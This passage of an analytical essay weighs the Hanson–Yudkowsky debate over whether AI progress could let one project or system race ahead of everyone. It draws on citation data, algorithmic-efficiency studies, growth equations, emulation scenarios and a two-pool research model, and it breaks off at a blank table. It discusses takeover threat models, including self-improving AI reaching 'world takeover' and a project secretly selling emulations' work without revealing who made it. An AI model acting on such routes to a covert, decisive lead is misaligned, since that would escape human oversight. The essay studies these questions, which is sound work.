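A project that found one huge improvement would need outsiders much less, so Hanson's case also depends on progress coming in many small steps rather than a few big lumps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said the best concrete measure of lumpiness is how often researchers cite one another's papers. The few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and he said this pattern is the same in every academic field. He also gave the example of locomotives, where the performance of the best engine of its day rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a lump, but thought it was no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

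Citations are a doubtful measure of this. They show how often researchers mention a paper, and a paper with twice the citations may not have led to twice the improvement in anything. It is also odd that the pattern is the same in every field, since some fields surely depend on big discoveries more than others. Perhaps citations mostly reflect academics' habits. Hanson allowed that fields might differ "in some more fundamental sense".

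He also used the lack of lumps to argue that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. That forecast looks much less plausible now, but he may still be right about lumps, because many small steps can add up quickly if enough people are taking them.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up much of Hanson's case for gradual progress. In a 2021 online exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that big jumps happen in neglected fields, where nobody has yet made the easy improvements, and become rare once many people are spending heavily on the same problem. He therefore expected AI to advance fairly smoothly as investment grew, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

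They tested the rule on several cases, including Go. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That gain would have taken sixteen years at the old rate, and Christiano's best guess was that DeepMind had put Go about ten years ahead of schedule. He attributed the jump to DeepMind putting a large team and far more computing power into a problem that had attracted little investment.

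Yudkowsky cited the Wright brothers, whose aeroplane flew when earlier designs with many of the same parts did not. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that flight became an industry as it did. He thought this also explained why so few people had been competing with the Wrights. He found the atomic bomb a harder case, near the limit of what he considered plausible. But the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country that he estimated accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's munitions spending. It shows that a very large project can make a sudden jump, but it is weak evidence that a small one could overtake everyone.

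Yudkowsky's favourite example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change to the brain led to language, science and spacecraft. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so large gains were still easy to make. Scott Alexander, in his account of the exchange, compares this to a company that makes brilliant products for years before it thinks to set up a sales department. On this view, AI companies will not overlook an easy change that makes their product ten times better.

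Yudkowsky's best reply was that even a crowded field can have neglected approaches. Somebody might spend a billion dollars on an unusual approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, while the industry was spending trillions overall. This is plausible, but it makes his view hard to test, because nobody can list the neglected approaches in advance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one measurable event to disagree about, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano at first put the chance at about 4 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but systems from two rival companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both reached the standard in July 2025, which shows that an advance can surprise forecasters without giving any one project a lead.

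### What drove progress in AI's algorithms

Researchers have recently begun to measure how much of the progress in AI research has come from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed to reach the same accuracy.

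Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the computation, and together they made training less than ten times as efficient. Two other changes mattered far more. One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older type called the LSTM. The other was a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. Extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, all the innovations together gave a 3,360-fold gain, or about 11.7 doublings of efficiency:

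| Innovation | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer replaces LSTM | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | about 2.6-fold | 1.4 |

Two innovations account for 88 per cent of the doublings, a very lumpy distribution. The Transformer looks like a big innovation that greatly improved a system's performance. Hanson said in his AI Impacts interview that he would be interested in examples of such innovations, and that they could change his view of intelligence.

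The small improvements also had a smaller combined effect than one might expect. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured in their small models, including the gain from the Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement. When they combined the changes in one model, the improvement was only 7.9-fold, presumably because some of the effects overlapped. A project that misses a hundred small improvements made elsewhere may therefore lose less than one would guess from their number.

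These results are quite uncertain. The largest model in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, which is tiny by current standards. The totals for 2023 come from extending the trends far beyond that size. The researchers also left out gains from better training data and better ways of splitting text into pieces, because they considered the available estimates too uncertain. Their 3,360-fold total is well short of 22,000-fold, and many small improvements could account for the difference.

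A few large ideas can still produce smooth progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold at a low standard of performance to 29-fold at a higher one, and to an estimated 77-fold at the scale of 2017's notable models. Developers were increasing their computation about fourfold each year, so this advantage kept growing for years after the Transformer's invention. Efficiency could then rise steadily even though most of the rise came from two discoveries. Yudkowsky could be right that single ideas are important, and Christiano could be right that progress is smooth.

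A small project would therefore also gain less from a big idea than a large one would. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the computation available for training. Even a sudden leap in algorithms from automated research would then not help until more chips were available. But the paper also suggests that labs may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might look for, and find, algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

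Hanson thinks a big insight usually needs many small ones to make it work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly noted that developers have to adapt an algorithmic breakthrough to existing hardware and software. It judged sudden, broad improvements in algorithms to be rare but possible.

Hanson's first premise therefore looks too strong for AI, since two ideas account for most of the progress that anyone has been able to trace. His second premise fares better. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022, and developers elsewhere adopted both, so no single project kept the benefit of these large advances. How far this would hold for a discovery that its owner kept secret depends on how quickly ideas leak between labs.

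### Numbers or difference

People can gain from outsiders because outsiders are more numerous, or because they think and work differently. Suppose that each of 1,000 researchers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem this year. If their chances are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeds. If they all think exactly alike, so that they succeed or fail together, that chance is only one in a thousand. If they form ten independent schools of thought, with everyone in a school thinking alike, it is about 1 per cent.

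Studies of firms slightly favour the view that the number of outsiders matters more than how different they are. Lucking and colleagues found large benefits from research by firms with similar patents, and Bloom and colleagues found that small firms' research benefits others less because more of it is in technological niches. So outsiders can be too different to help. But when Lucking and colleagues also counted research in related fields, the estimated gain in sales from a 10 per cent larger pool of outside research rose from about 2.3 per cent to 2.6 per cent, which is a faint sign that some difference is useful.

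The other studies cannot separate the effect of having more people from the effect of having more varied people. Foreign researchers may have helped the United States because they had different ideas, or because there were more of them than the country could have trained itself. The Old World had both the most people and the widest range of crops, climates and ways of life. Henrich's model requires variation, but that variation can come from luck in learning, which may differ even between very similar minds.

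To separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of its variety, someone would have to enlarge the group without making it more varied. That is almost impossible with people, because each new person brings a different upbringing and experience. A project that runs many copies of one AI system could come much closer. Whether those copies could replace outsiders depends partly on how differently they work.

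## Yudkowsky's case that improvements stay inside one system

The firms, countries and isolated peoples that economists and anthropologists have studied all invented better tools, but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that their history is evidence of what happens when an AI improves its own ability to think. He argues that AI would rise fast because growth behaves differently when a system improves itself. He also argues that the rise would be local, because AIs with different designs cannot easily trade what they have learned, so gains compound within the system that made them. In a post of 1 December 2008, reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he noted that most critics objected to his claim about speed, while Hanson objected to his claim that the rise would be local.

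### When a system works on itself

Yudkowsky divides the work behind any solution into levels. The top level is the process that built the mind, which for people was natural selection. The levels below it are, in order, the mind's own workings, methods of discovery such as science, ordinary knowledge, and the particular problem, such as designing a bridge. People have made great progress on every level from science down, but they did so with brains that he thinks have hardly changed in ten thousand years.

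If a programmer asks an AI to write a chess program, the AI uses its existing abilities without changing them. If the programmer instead asks for a better way of storing and retrieving memories, the AI can install the result in itself and start the next problem with a better memory. Yudkowsky uses "recursion" to mean this process, in which a mind's work on a particular problem changes the mind itself. He objects to applying the word to farming or science, since neither rewired anyone's brain.

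He illustrates the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If *y* is the total and *m* the yearly payment, then *y* = *mt*. An owner who buys more bonds with each payment also earns interest on the interest, so growth depends on how much has already accumulated:

d*y*/d*t* = *my*

The solution is an exponential curve, *y* = e^(*mt*), which eventually overtakes any straight line. But the bond example does not distinguish AI from the world economy, which already reinvests its output and grows roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that if unchanging brains have produced exponential progress, brains that improve along with everything else should produce faster than exponential progress.

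Yudkowsky illustrated the speedup with a simple model the same month. In it, computers double in power every 18 months while humans design them. The designers then become software running on the newest computers, so better chips make them think faster. If *y* is the logarithm of computing power, Yudkowsky's equation is d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, and its solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*). After that change, computing power would double in 13 months, grow tenfold in just under two years, and become infinite at about 26 months. At the old pace, it would have grown less than threefold by then.

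Yudkowsky did not think the curve would go to infinity. Hanson's more basic objection was that research labs want more from their staff than speed. A chipmaker such as Intel will accept fewer working hours from someone with more experience or a lower salary, so a model based only on speed leaves out a great deal. A new chip also takes months to manufacture and test, however quickly its designers think.

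### Die out or run away

Yudkowsky thinks that when a system improves itself, its progress should either "flatline or blow up", and that a gradual rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. His examples of flatlining are the optimising compiler and Eurisko, which both soon stopped improving.

For the second, Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As the team drew out the last control rod in steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. Then they pulled it out another twelve inches, and the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes. The multiplication factor *k* had reached 1.0006. If it had been only slightly lower, at 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky admitted that an AI would grow less smoothly than a reactor,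 because it has to invent a new improvement each time.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds a detail that weakens the case for a very fast rise. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late, when the products of fission decay, and the Chicago reaction could not have sustained itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. An AI that could test changes to itself in seconds would be like the faster reaction, and one that had to wait weeks for each training run would be more like the Chicago reactor.

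There is also a wide range between dying out and running away. Suppose that a system's capability *y* starts at 1 and grows at the rate *y*^*p*, where *p* measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress:

| *p* | Capability after 1 period | After 1.9 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | passed every limit at 2 periods |

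When *p* is 0.5, the system is still improving after ten periods, but by a smaller percentage each time. The same is true for any value of *p* between 0 and 1. A gradual rise therefore does not need the fine tuning that Yudkowsky supposed, although steady exponential growth does, because it requires *p* to be exactly 1.

Yudkowsky's evidence against diminishing returns comes from evolution. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the last stage of our ancestors' development did not take ten times as long as the stage before. Natural selection, searching blindly, seems not to have slowed on the way to human intelligence. He also saw no reason for a slowdown to begin just above our level, since human thinking has many obvious flaws that a designer could correct. Hanson did not see how this followed, and said he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without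 having any idea how to make a car.

Hanson's main reply was that many of the factors behind growth already speed one another up, yet overall growth is nearly always exponential. Anyone can get infinite growth from a model by picking two of these factors and ignoring diminishing returns. A real foom would require a feedback loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

Hanson also considered an AI project that found twenty deep insights, each of which doubled its effectiveness and so led it to the next, making it about a million times as effective overall. He thought this was nowhere near enough, because he estimated that going from insignificance to world takeover would take about sixty doublings. Yudkowsky expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, after which it would need to improve between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it could develop nanotechnology.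 By that estimate, Hanson's twenty insights would suffice. So they disagreed about how much the AI had to improve as well as about how quickly returns would diminish.

If everyone speeds up together, the rise is fast but not local. In the Jane Street debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that speeding up one system while everything else stays the same makes a local explosion more likely. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a trick that produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it. A rival is very unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds. But if the rise takes a year, rivals have time to learn what the leader has done, and it matters a great deal whether they can use it.

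### Why gains would stay put

Yudkowsky addressed this in his post "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" of 3 December 2008. He began by describing the future he thought Hanson expected, warning that he might have misunderstood it. In this future, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and skills widely. Each is at least as good as a person in its own specialty, but none is more capable than a human overall. The AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy improve together, and trading partners everywhere benefit. Growth compounds as it does today, but with a much shorter doubling time.

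He did not think this could happen, and his first reason concerned specialisation. Each human skill depends on many parts of the brain exchanging information, much as a factory depends on its suppliers. He thought an AI that could do biology research as well as a person, but nothing else, would be as odd as an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs. An AI good enough to replace a researcher could learn many other jobs, so it would need trading partners less.

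He then considered whether AIs could trade what they had learned. In 2008 a programmer could download a database of chess games, but could not buy another program's understanding of chess and add it to their own program. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with identical code would struggle to exchange ideas. If both saw an apple for the first time and built further thoughts on the concepts they formed, those thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Exchange would be far harder between AIs with different designs. As computing became cheaper, it would be easier for each AI to relearn from the raw data.

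The same barrier would apply to improvements in code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with a different program. Yudkowsky accepted that general insights would be easier to trade, but he thought that only AIs able to do AI theory could adapt them to their own designs, and that such AIs would be sophisticated enough to start the intelligence explosion themselves. Until then, AIs would have great difficulty sharing improvements, so each one's gains would compound within its own system.

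This reasoning has a gap, because human researchers can read about an improvement to one system and rebuild it in another without the AIs trading anything. They were already doing so in 2008. Yudkowsky noted that only a few algorithms had caught on generally at the time. But a few would be enough to spread most of the gains if they were the most important ones, as the Transformer later was.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if the AIs shared everything, humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in", because nobody can install a new algorithm in a biological brain. He told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs would not outrun each other than that they would not outrun us. This point may matter more for human safety, but it does not help the case for a local explosion, because no single project has out-innovated the rest if thousands of AIs belonging to many owners leave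 people behind together.

### Hanson's answer about standards

Three days later Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every technology first appears in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. He mentioned steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail as forms that lost out. Once people find out what works, they adopt common standards, and competitors focus on small variations. Firms that keep unusual designs usually become marginal because they cannot use what everyone else is making.

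Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine any two of the designs shown at conferences on general AI exchanging knowledge. Hanson replied that this incompatibility reflected a young field and need not be permanent. Visionaries always take incompatible approaches, he argued, while companies that sell software try much harder to be compatible. He added that a loner who starts from scratch rarely beats an established group whose members can build on one another's work.

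The next day he explained why he thought locality was the real point of disagreement. He distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modules that developers can add or swap. If AI improves mostly through better content, and developers share an architecture, then the whole industry could grow very quickly and it would be hard to imagine one project pulling far ahead. If a few architectural insights matter most, one project might find them first. Hanson thought content mattered more, based on his own years in AI research.

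Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more here than their argument suggests. In mid-November Hanson had listed the conditions that affect how far the best competitor will beat the others. Leaks and shared standards reduce the winner's margin, and designs that depend on a few crucial choices increase it. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and added some of his own, including how much the competitors' designs differ. They disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI.

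### Why the leading country is not far ahead

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 and asked why, if knowledge helps people find more knowledge, the leading nation hasn't left the others far behind. That it hasn't seems to count against his view.

The growth formula shows why this is puzzling. Suppose two countries share nothing and grow by the same formula, one starting at 1 and the other at 0.9, so that the leader is about 11 per cent ahead. If *p* is 1, it stays 11 per cent ahead. If *p* is 1.5, then after 1.9 periods the leader has reached 400 and the follower only about 92, which makes the leader more than four times as large.

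Yudkowsky answers that countries do share their discoveries, usually soon after making them, and that a country that is behind can import knowledge more easily than the leader can produce it. For example, China's economy was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3. His claim that knowledge spreads between countries is consistent with Eaton and Kortum's estimates of how much growth comes from foreign technology. But it also means that we cannot use the history of nations to predict what would happen if a self-improving AI's discoveries stayed inside it, as Yudkowsky imagines they would.

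He went on to describe two extreme futures, and most of the difference between them comes down to five conditions:

| | Gains stay in one system | Gains spread |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Too varied for AIs to trade what they learn | Similar enough to swap knowledge and code |
| Research results | Leading projects keep most of them secret | Projects sell or publish nearly all of them |
| Number of projects | Few | Very many |
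| Main source of improvement | The AI's own changes to itself | The wider economy and outside researchers |
| Projects that fall behind | Fall further behind | Catch up cheaply |

Whether a project keeps a discovery secret depends partly on what the secret is worth. Yudkowsky compared an ordinary innovation to a Stephen King novel, which earns King far more from hundreds of thousands of readers than it would if he kept it to himself. But if a project could use a discovery to overtake everyone within seconds, no buyer could offer enough to make selling it worthwhile. This connects his two arguments, because the faster a project can reinvest a discovery, the more reason it has to keep it secret.

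Yudkowsky still expected something closer to the local extreme, mainly because he thought the returns from self-improvement would be large enough to outweigh most other conditions. The variety of AI designs had become a lesser reason, and he gave some ground to Hanson on it. Chess programs had improved faster once their developers began sharing source code, and he wrote that this and Hanson's argument about standards had persuaded him that the collective future was "not completely unthinkable". So by 2013 his case for locality rested mostly on speed, about which there was much less evidence.

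### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's example of gains that did not spread is human evolution. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* suggests that one improvement led to another. Yudkowsky guesses that modelling other minds helped our ancestors model their own, which helped with language, which led to politics, which rewarded wit. This chain never started in chimpanzees, and they could not borrow its results because genes do not pass between the two species. Chimpanzees therefore fell further and further behind, whereas a poor country can catch up.

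Hanson attributes the same gap to culture. After the 2011 debate he wrote that the key human advantage was accumulating insights and passing them on. Language made culture more precise and portable, and free hands and wide travel gave people more use for it. Chimpanzees have some culture, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, after which the gains come quickly. In his view, this required no great improvement in the brain's architecture.

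Yudkowsky and Hanson differ about what made humans powerful, but they largely agree that chimpanzees were left behind because they could not use what humans had gained. In Yudkowsky's account the useful genes could not cross between species, and in Hanson's the chimpanzees could not copy human culture or make themselves useful to it. Hanson added that latecomers to the farming and industrial revolutions, by contrast, still made big gains. The example therefore supports the claim that a group gets far ahead when nobody else can use its improvements, but it is not evidence about whether rival AI labs are in that position. Their researchers can read the same papers and rent similar computers, so the labs look more like China and Australia than like humans and chimpanzees.

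### How the predictions fared

The debaters also made opposing predictions about how machines would acquire knowledge. After Eurisko stalled, Douglas Lenat concluded that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. He started Cyc, in which people entered facts about the world by hand so that the system would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this theory plausible. He admired the size and range of what Cyc had collected, and he expected serious AI projects to import it if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought. He also called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical architecture would be enough for human-level intelligence.

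Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. "You can't get knowledge into a computer that way," he wrote. He proposed replacing every English word in such a system with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. By 2011 Hanson accepted that Cyc was not learning fast, and he allowed that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since today's language models learn from ordinary text and their developers did not need it.

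But he did not foresee the method that worked. In December 2008 he was just as dismissive of neural networks, the technique behind all the leading models, because people used them without understanding how they solved problems. He also expected that a well-designed mind would need much less data than a person does. Hanson came closer about data. In the comments on "Shared AI Wins" he told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Models now do almost exactly this by training on a large part of what people have written, although nobody had to enter the facts by hand.

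Hanson was more accurate about designs. Much as he predicted, the great variety that Yudkowsky saw at conferences has largely disappeared. Most leading systems now use the Transformer or something close to it, for images and speech as well as text, so an improvement that one lab publishes is often useful to all the others.

It is harder to say who was right about trading learned content, but Yudkowsky was partly right that separate minds would store their thoughts in different forms. Developers can often combine some of the skills of two networks that started as copies of the same model by averaging their internal numbers. They can also attach an image-processing network to a language model with fairly little extra training. But averaging usually fails when the two networks were trained separately from the start, and labs often train a new flagship model from scratch rather than build on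 the old one.

It turned out to matter less than he expected, because language models produce text, and other models can learn from text whatever their design. A developer can pass on much of what one model has learned by training another on its answers. Yudkowsky had said that AIs would find it easier to share data and repeat the learning, and this is roughly what happens. Sharing data lets gains spread when one AI's output serves as another's data, though he counted it as a reason for gains to stay local. Gains can't spread this way if a lab keeps its best model to itself and outsiders never see the answers.

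The condition about designs, one of the five in the table, has turned out in Hanson's favor. Secrecy and the small number of leading projects could still keep gains local, but neither depends on AIs being unable to understand one another.

### Disputes over the score

Yudkowsky and Hanson have both cited later events as support for their views. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games and surpassed the original AlphaGo within days. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a good architecture can do without centuries of accumulated human knowledge. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress in narrow fields. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see the whole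 map, began by imitating human players.

A detailed 2023 scoring of the debate's predictions put Hanson slightly ahead. It credited Yudkowsky on Cyc and for expecting AI to arrive before brain emulations, and Hanson on shared designs, tradable knowledge and the importance of computing power. Readers disputed much of this. Some thought Hanson's general picture of many hand-built modules didn't allow for a single network that learns almost everything, and that this was a bigger mistake than any of Yudkowsky's. Others thought Yudkowsky deserved the point on tradable knowledge, because labs discard so much of what their old models learned.

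They also disagreed about whether progress had come from a few large insights or many small ones. One reader concluded that if a prediction's date has passed and people still argue about whether it came true, it was probably too vague. That seems fair for several of these predictions, though not for the one about Cyc.

Computing power bears most directly on whether one project could pull away. Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind of roughly human ability, given the right program. Since then, nearly every major advance has used far more computing power than the last. His defenders reply that people in 2008 would have made faster progress with today's research papers than with today's chips alone. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, which suggests that the papers and the chips are each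 worth much less without the other.

If Yudkowsky's guess had been right, a few people with the right idea could have started a local explosion in a basement, and nobody could have known in advance where. The cost of computing makes this very unlikely. But it also limits frontier AI research to the handful of companies that can afford it, and any of them would start with far more than a tiny share of the world's AI resources.

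## Replacing outside contributors with internal copies

The few companies that can afford frontier AI research employ thousands of people, but most AI researchers work elsewhere. If Hanson is right that innovation needs many contributors, no lab can do without those outsiders. One answer accepts his premise but denies that the contributors have to be outsiders. A project with automated researchers can run many copies of them on its own computers, and these copies can do the work it used to depend on other people to do.

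This *replacement reply* assumes less than Yudkowsky's case because it doesn't require anyone to discover a deep insight into how thinking works. Progress can still come from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expects, provided the project has enough workers of its own to find them. Hanson's conclusion could then be false even if his first two premises are true.

### Who makes the reply

Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the research group Forethought, describes the idea in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. He imagines a company running thousands or millions of copies of an AI that does research as well as a top human scientist. For comparison, he says there may be only "double digits" of top researchers behind today's biggest AI innovations. That estimate goes further than the replacement reply, because it suggests that progress never needed so many contributors. Hanson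 would answer that it leaves out the thousands of people who make the big ideas work. The replacement reply doesn't depend on the estimate, since a million copies could both come up with the big ideas and make them work, if they were good enough.

Dean Ball, who wrote the February 2026 FAI post predicting lab workforces in the hundreds of thousands, imagines a lab with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. He thinks models already code better than many human researchers but rarely come up with interesting hypotheses. A brilliant researcher could still use large numbers of automated junior researchers to test many variations of an idea. If Ball is right, copies would first replace the people who make small improvements, the contributors Hanson thought a small team could never do without.

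Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a large group that includes people at OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate how many copies a lab could run in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the daily capacity by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while frontier companies employ only thousands.

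The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's computing power for running models, much of which is used to serve customers. But even a tenth of the lowest figure would be 200,000 researchers, far more than any lab could hire.

### Hanson's exception for emulations

In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, Hanson allowed that it might be possible to move a lot of intelligence from humans to machines at once, instead of creating it. He set this possibility aside because it belonged to a different scenario, about emulations. He accepted that emulations might bring a sudden gain, since an emulation that almost works is not very useful. A project might have nothing to sell for years and then quickly acquire a worker as good as the person it had copied.

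Hanson had considered that scenario in "Emulations Go Foom", a post of 22 November 2008 reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He thought one group would eventually build an emulation that was sane and cooperative, and that the news would attract enormous investment to its rivals. He could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

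The leader would then try to make its emulation cheaper to run. Hanson thought it would easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude, but that further cuts would then be hard. Once an emulation cost much less than the wages of the people it could replace, some project would start selling, because the revenue would be too tempting to pass up even at the risk of leaks. He thought the leader's owners might become fabulously rich, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But he did not see how one project could get far enough ahead to take over the world.

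Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, replied the same day that the project could copy its own engineers. When an emulation costs less to run than an engineer earns, copying an engineer is cheaper than hiring outsiders or collaborating with competitors. A copy could also learn an unfamiliar subject while running at high speed, and the project could then duplicate it many times. The supply of computing hardware, rather than of experts, would then limit the project's research.

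Shulman described the effect with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design. The project has *h* units of hardware, and each unit can run *e* emulated researchers. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* rises as *s* does, because better software runs more researchers on the same machines. If the project has little hardware, each improvement adds only a few researchers, and diminishing returns may cancel the gain. With a large amount of hardware, the same improvement adds many more researchers, and Shulman expected an intelligence explosion.

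Shulman thought that a government would probably supply the hardware after seizing the technology under national security laws. Otherwise, the project might pay for the hardware by selling the emulations' work online, such as games and books, without revealing who had made it. Either way, the project would have more than the tiny share of the world's resources that Hanson assumed in his third premise.

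Hanson replied to Shulman that being good at making emulations does not necessarily help a project make cheaper ones, since anyone else with money can also invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations gets the cheapest research done. Hanson told him to review *opportunity cost*, which is what someone gives up by using a thing in one way instead of another. Suppose a copy costs $10 an hour to run and could earn $100 an hour from customers. Each hour it spends on the project's own research then costs the project $100. A rival that rents a copy pays the same $100, so by this reasoning the owner has no cost advantage in research. Hanson added that firms would merge into huge conglomerates if buying from themselves were such a bargain, but that conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

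The argument works if the project rents its copies to everyone, but if it keeps them off the market, rivals can't get any. The project also couldn't rent out a million copies at $100 an hour without driving the price down, so the opportunity cost of using most of them internally would be much lower than that. Shulman thought a project would do better to wait before selling, since a sale would end its sole control of the design and expose it to competition.

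The economist James Miller raised a different difficulty. A rival that expected to profit in the long run could borrow as much as it needed, so higher earnings would give the leader no financial advantage. He seems right about this, but money helps the rival only if it can buy the design or work it out in time. Shulman's case therefore depends on how long only the leader knows how to make cheap emulations.

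AI fits Hanson's exception less well than emulations do. An automated researcher that almost works is already useful, so labs can sell it and rivals can study it long before it fully replaces anyone. That makes a sudden gain less likely. But like emulation, training on human writing moves a great deal of human knowledge into a machine that its owner can copy.

### Two pools of research

Shulman measured knowledge in researcher-years, so a million copies working for an hour would contribute as much as one person working full time for about 500 years. This overstates their contribution, because the copies would have no time to learn from one another's results and many would duplicate work. A model in which copies replace outside contributors has to account for these limits and for the discoveries that people outside the project continue to make.

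Suppose that all AI research takes place in two pools, one inside the project and one outside it. The speed of progress in each pool is

inside rate = (E_in + *a* × E_out)^λ

outside rate = (E_out + *b* × E_in)^λ

E_in is the research effort inside the project, and E_out is the combined effort of all other AI developers. Effort is the number of researchers multiplied by their speed and the quality of their work, where an average human researcher counts as 1 on both. A hundred copies that work ten times as fast as an average human researcher, at the same quality, therefore count as 1,000.

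The share of outsiders' work that the project can use is *a*, and the share of the project's work that outsiders can use is *b*. Both range from 0 to 1. A lab that reads every published paper but publishes nothing might have an *a* close to 1 and a *b* close to 0.

The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. Ord (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes effect" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate. Ten times the effort brings ten times the progress if λ is 1, but only 2.5 times if λ is 0.4.

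Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI research. Ord takes it to be at most 1, as does *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews that give a rough idea of how far below 1 it might be. The AI researchers interviewed thought that abundant AI labour might make progress between 2 and 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure. If "abundant" means a thousand times as much labour as now, their answers imply a λ between 0.1 and 0.43.

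Ball's guesses cover a wider range. He doubts that ten times as many researchers would find efficiency gains ten times as fast (λ = 1). He suggests that automated researchers might only double the rate, or raise it by 20 per cent. If these figures also refer to a tenfold increase in researchers, λ is 0.3 or 0.08.

Historical data suggest a much higher λ. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and get 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But those estimates measure labour imperfectly, by counting people who published papers. Computing power also grew rapidly in those years, and Chan and colleagues warn that it may account for some of the apparent returns to research. A λ of 0.4 is therefore a fairly cautious choice, near the top of the range that the interviews imply and far below the historical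 figure.

### Four cases

The cases below are illustrative and assume that a lab has 2,000 human researchers, that other developers have 100,000 between them, and that λ is 0.4. In the last case, the lab also owns 15 per cent of the computing power used for AI research. The number of outside researchers and the lab's share of computing power are not based on measurements.

| Illustrative case | Effort inside | Effort outside | *a* | *b* | Lab's rate ÷ outside rate |
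|---|---|---|---|---|---|
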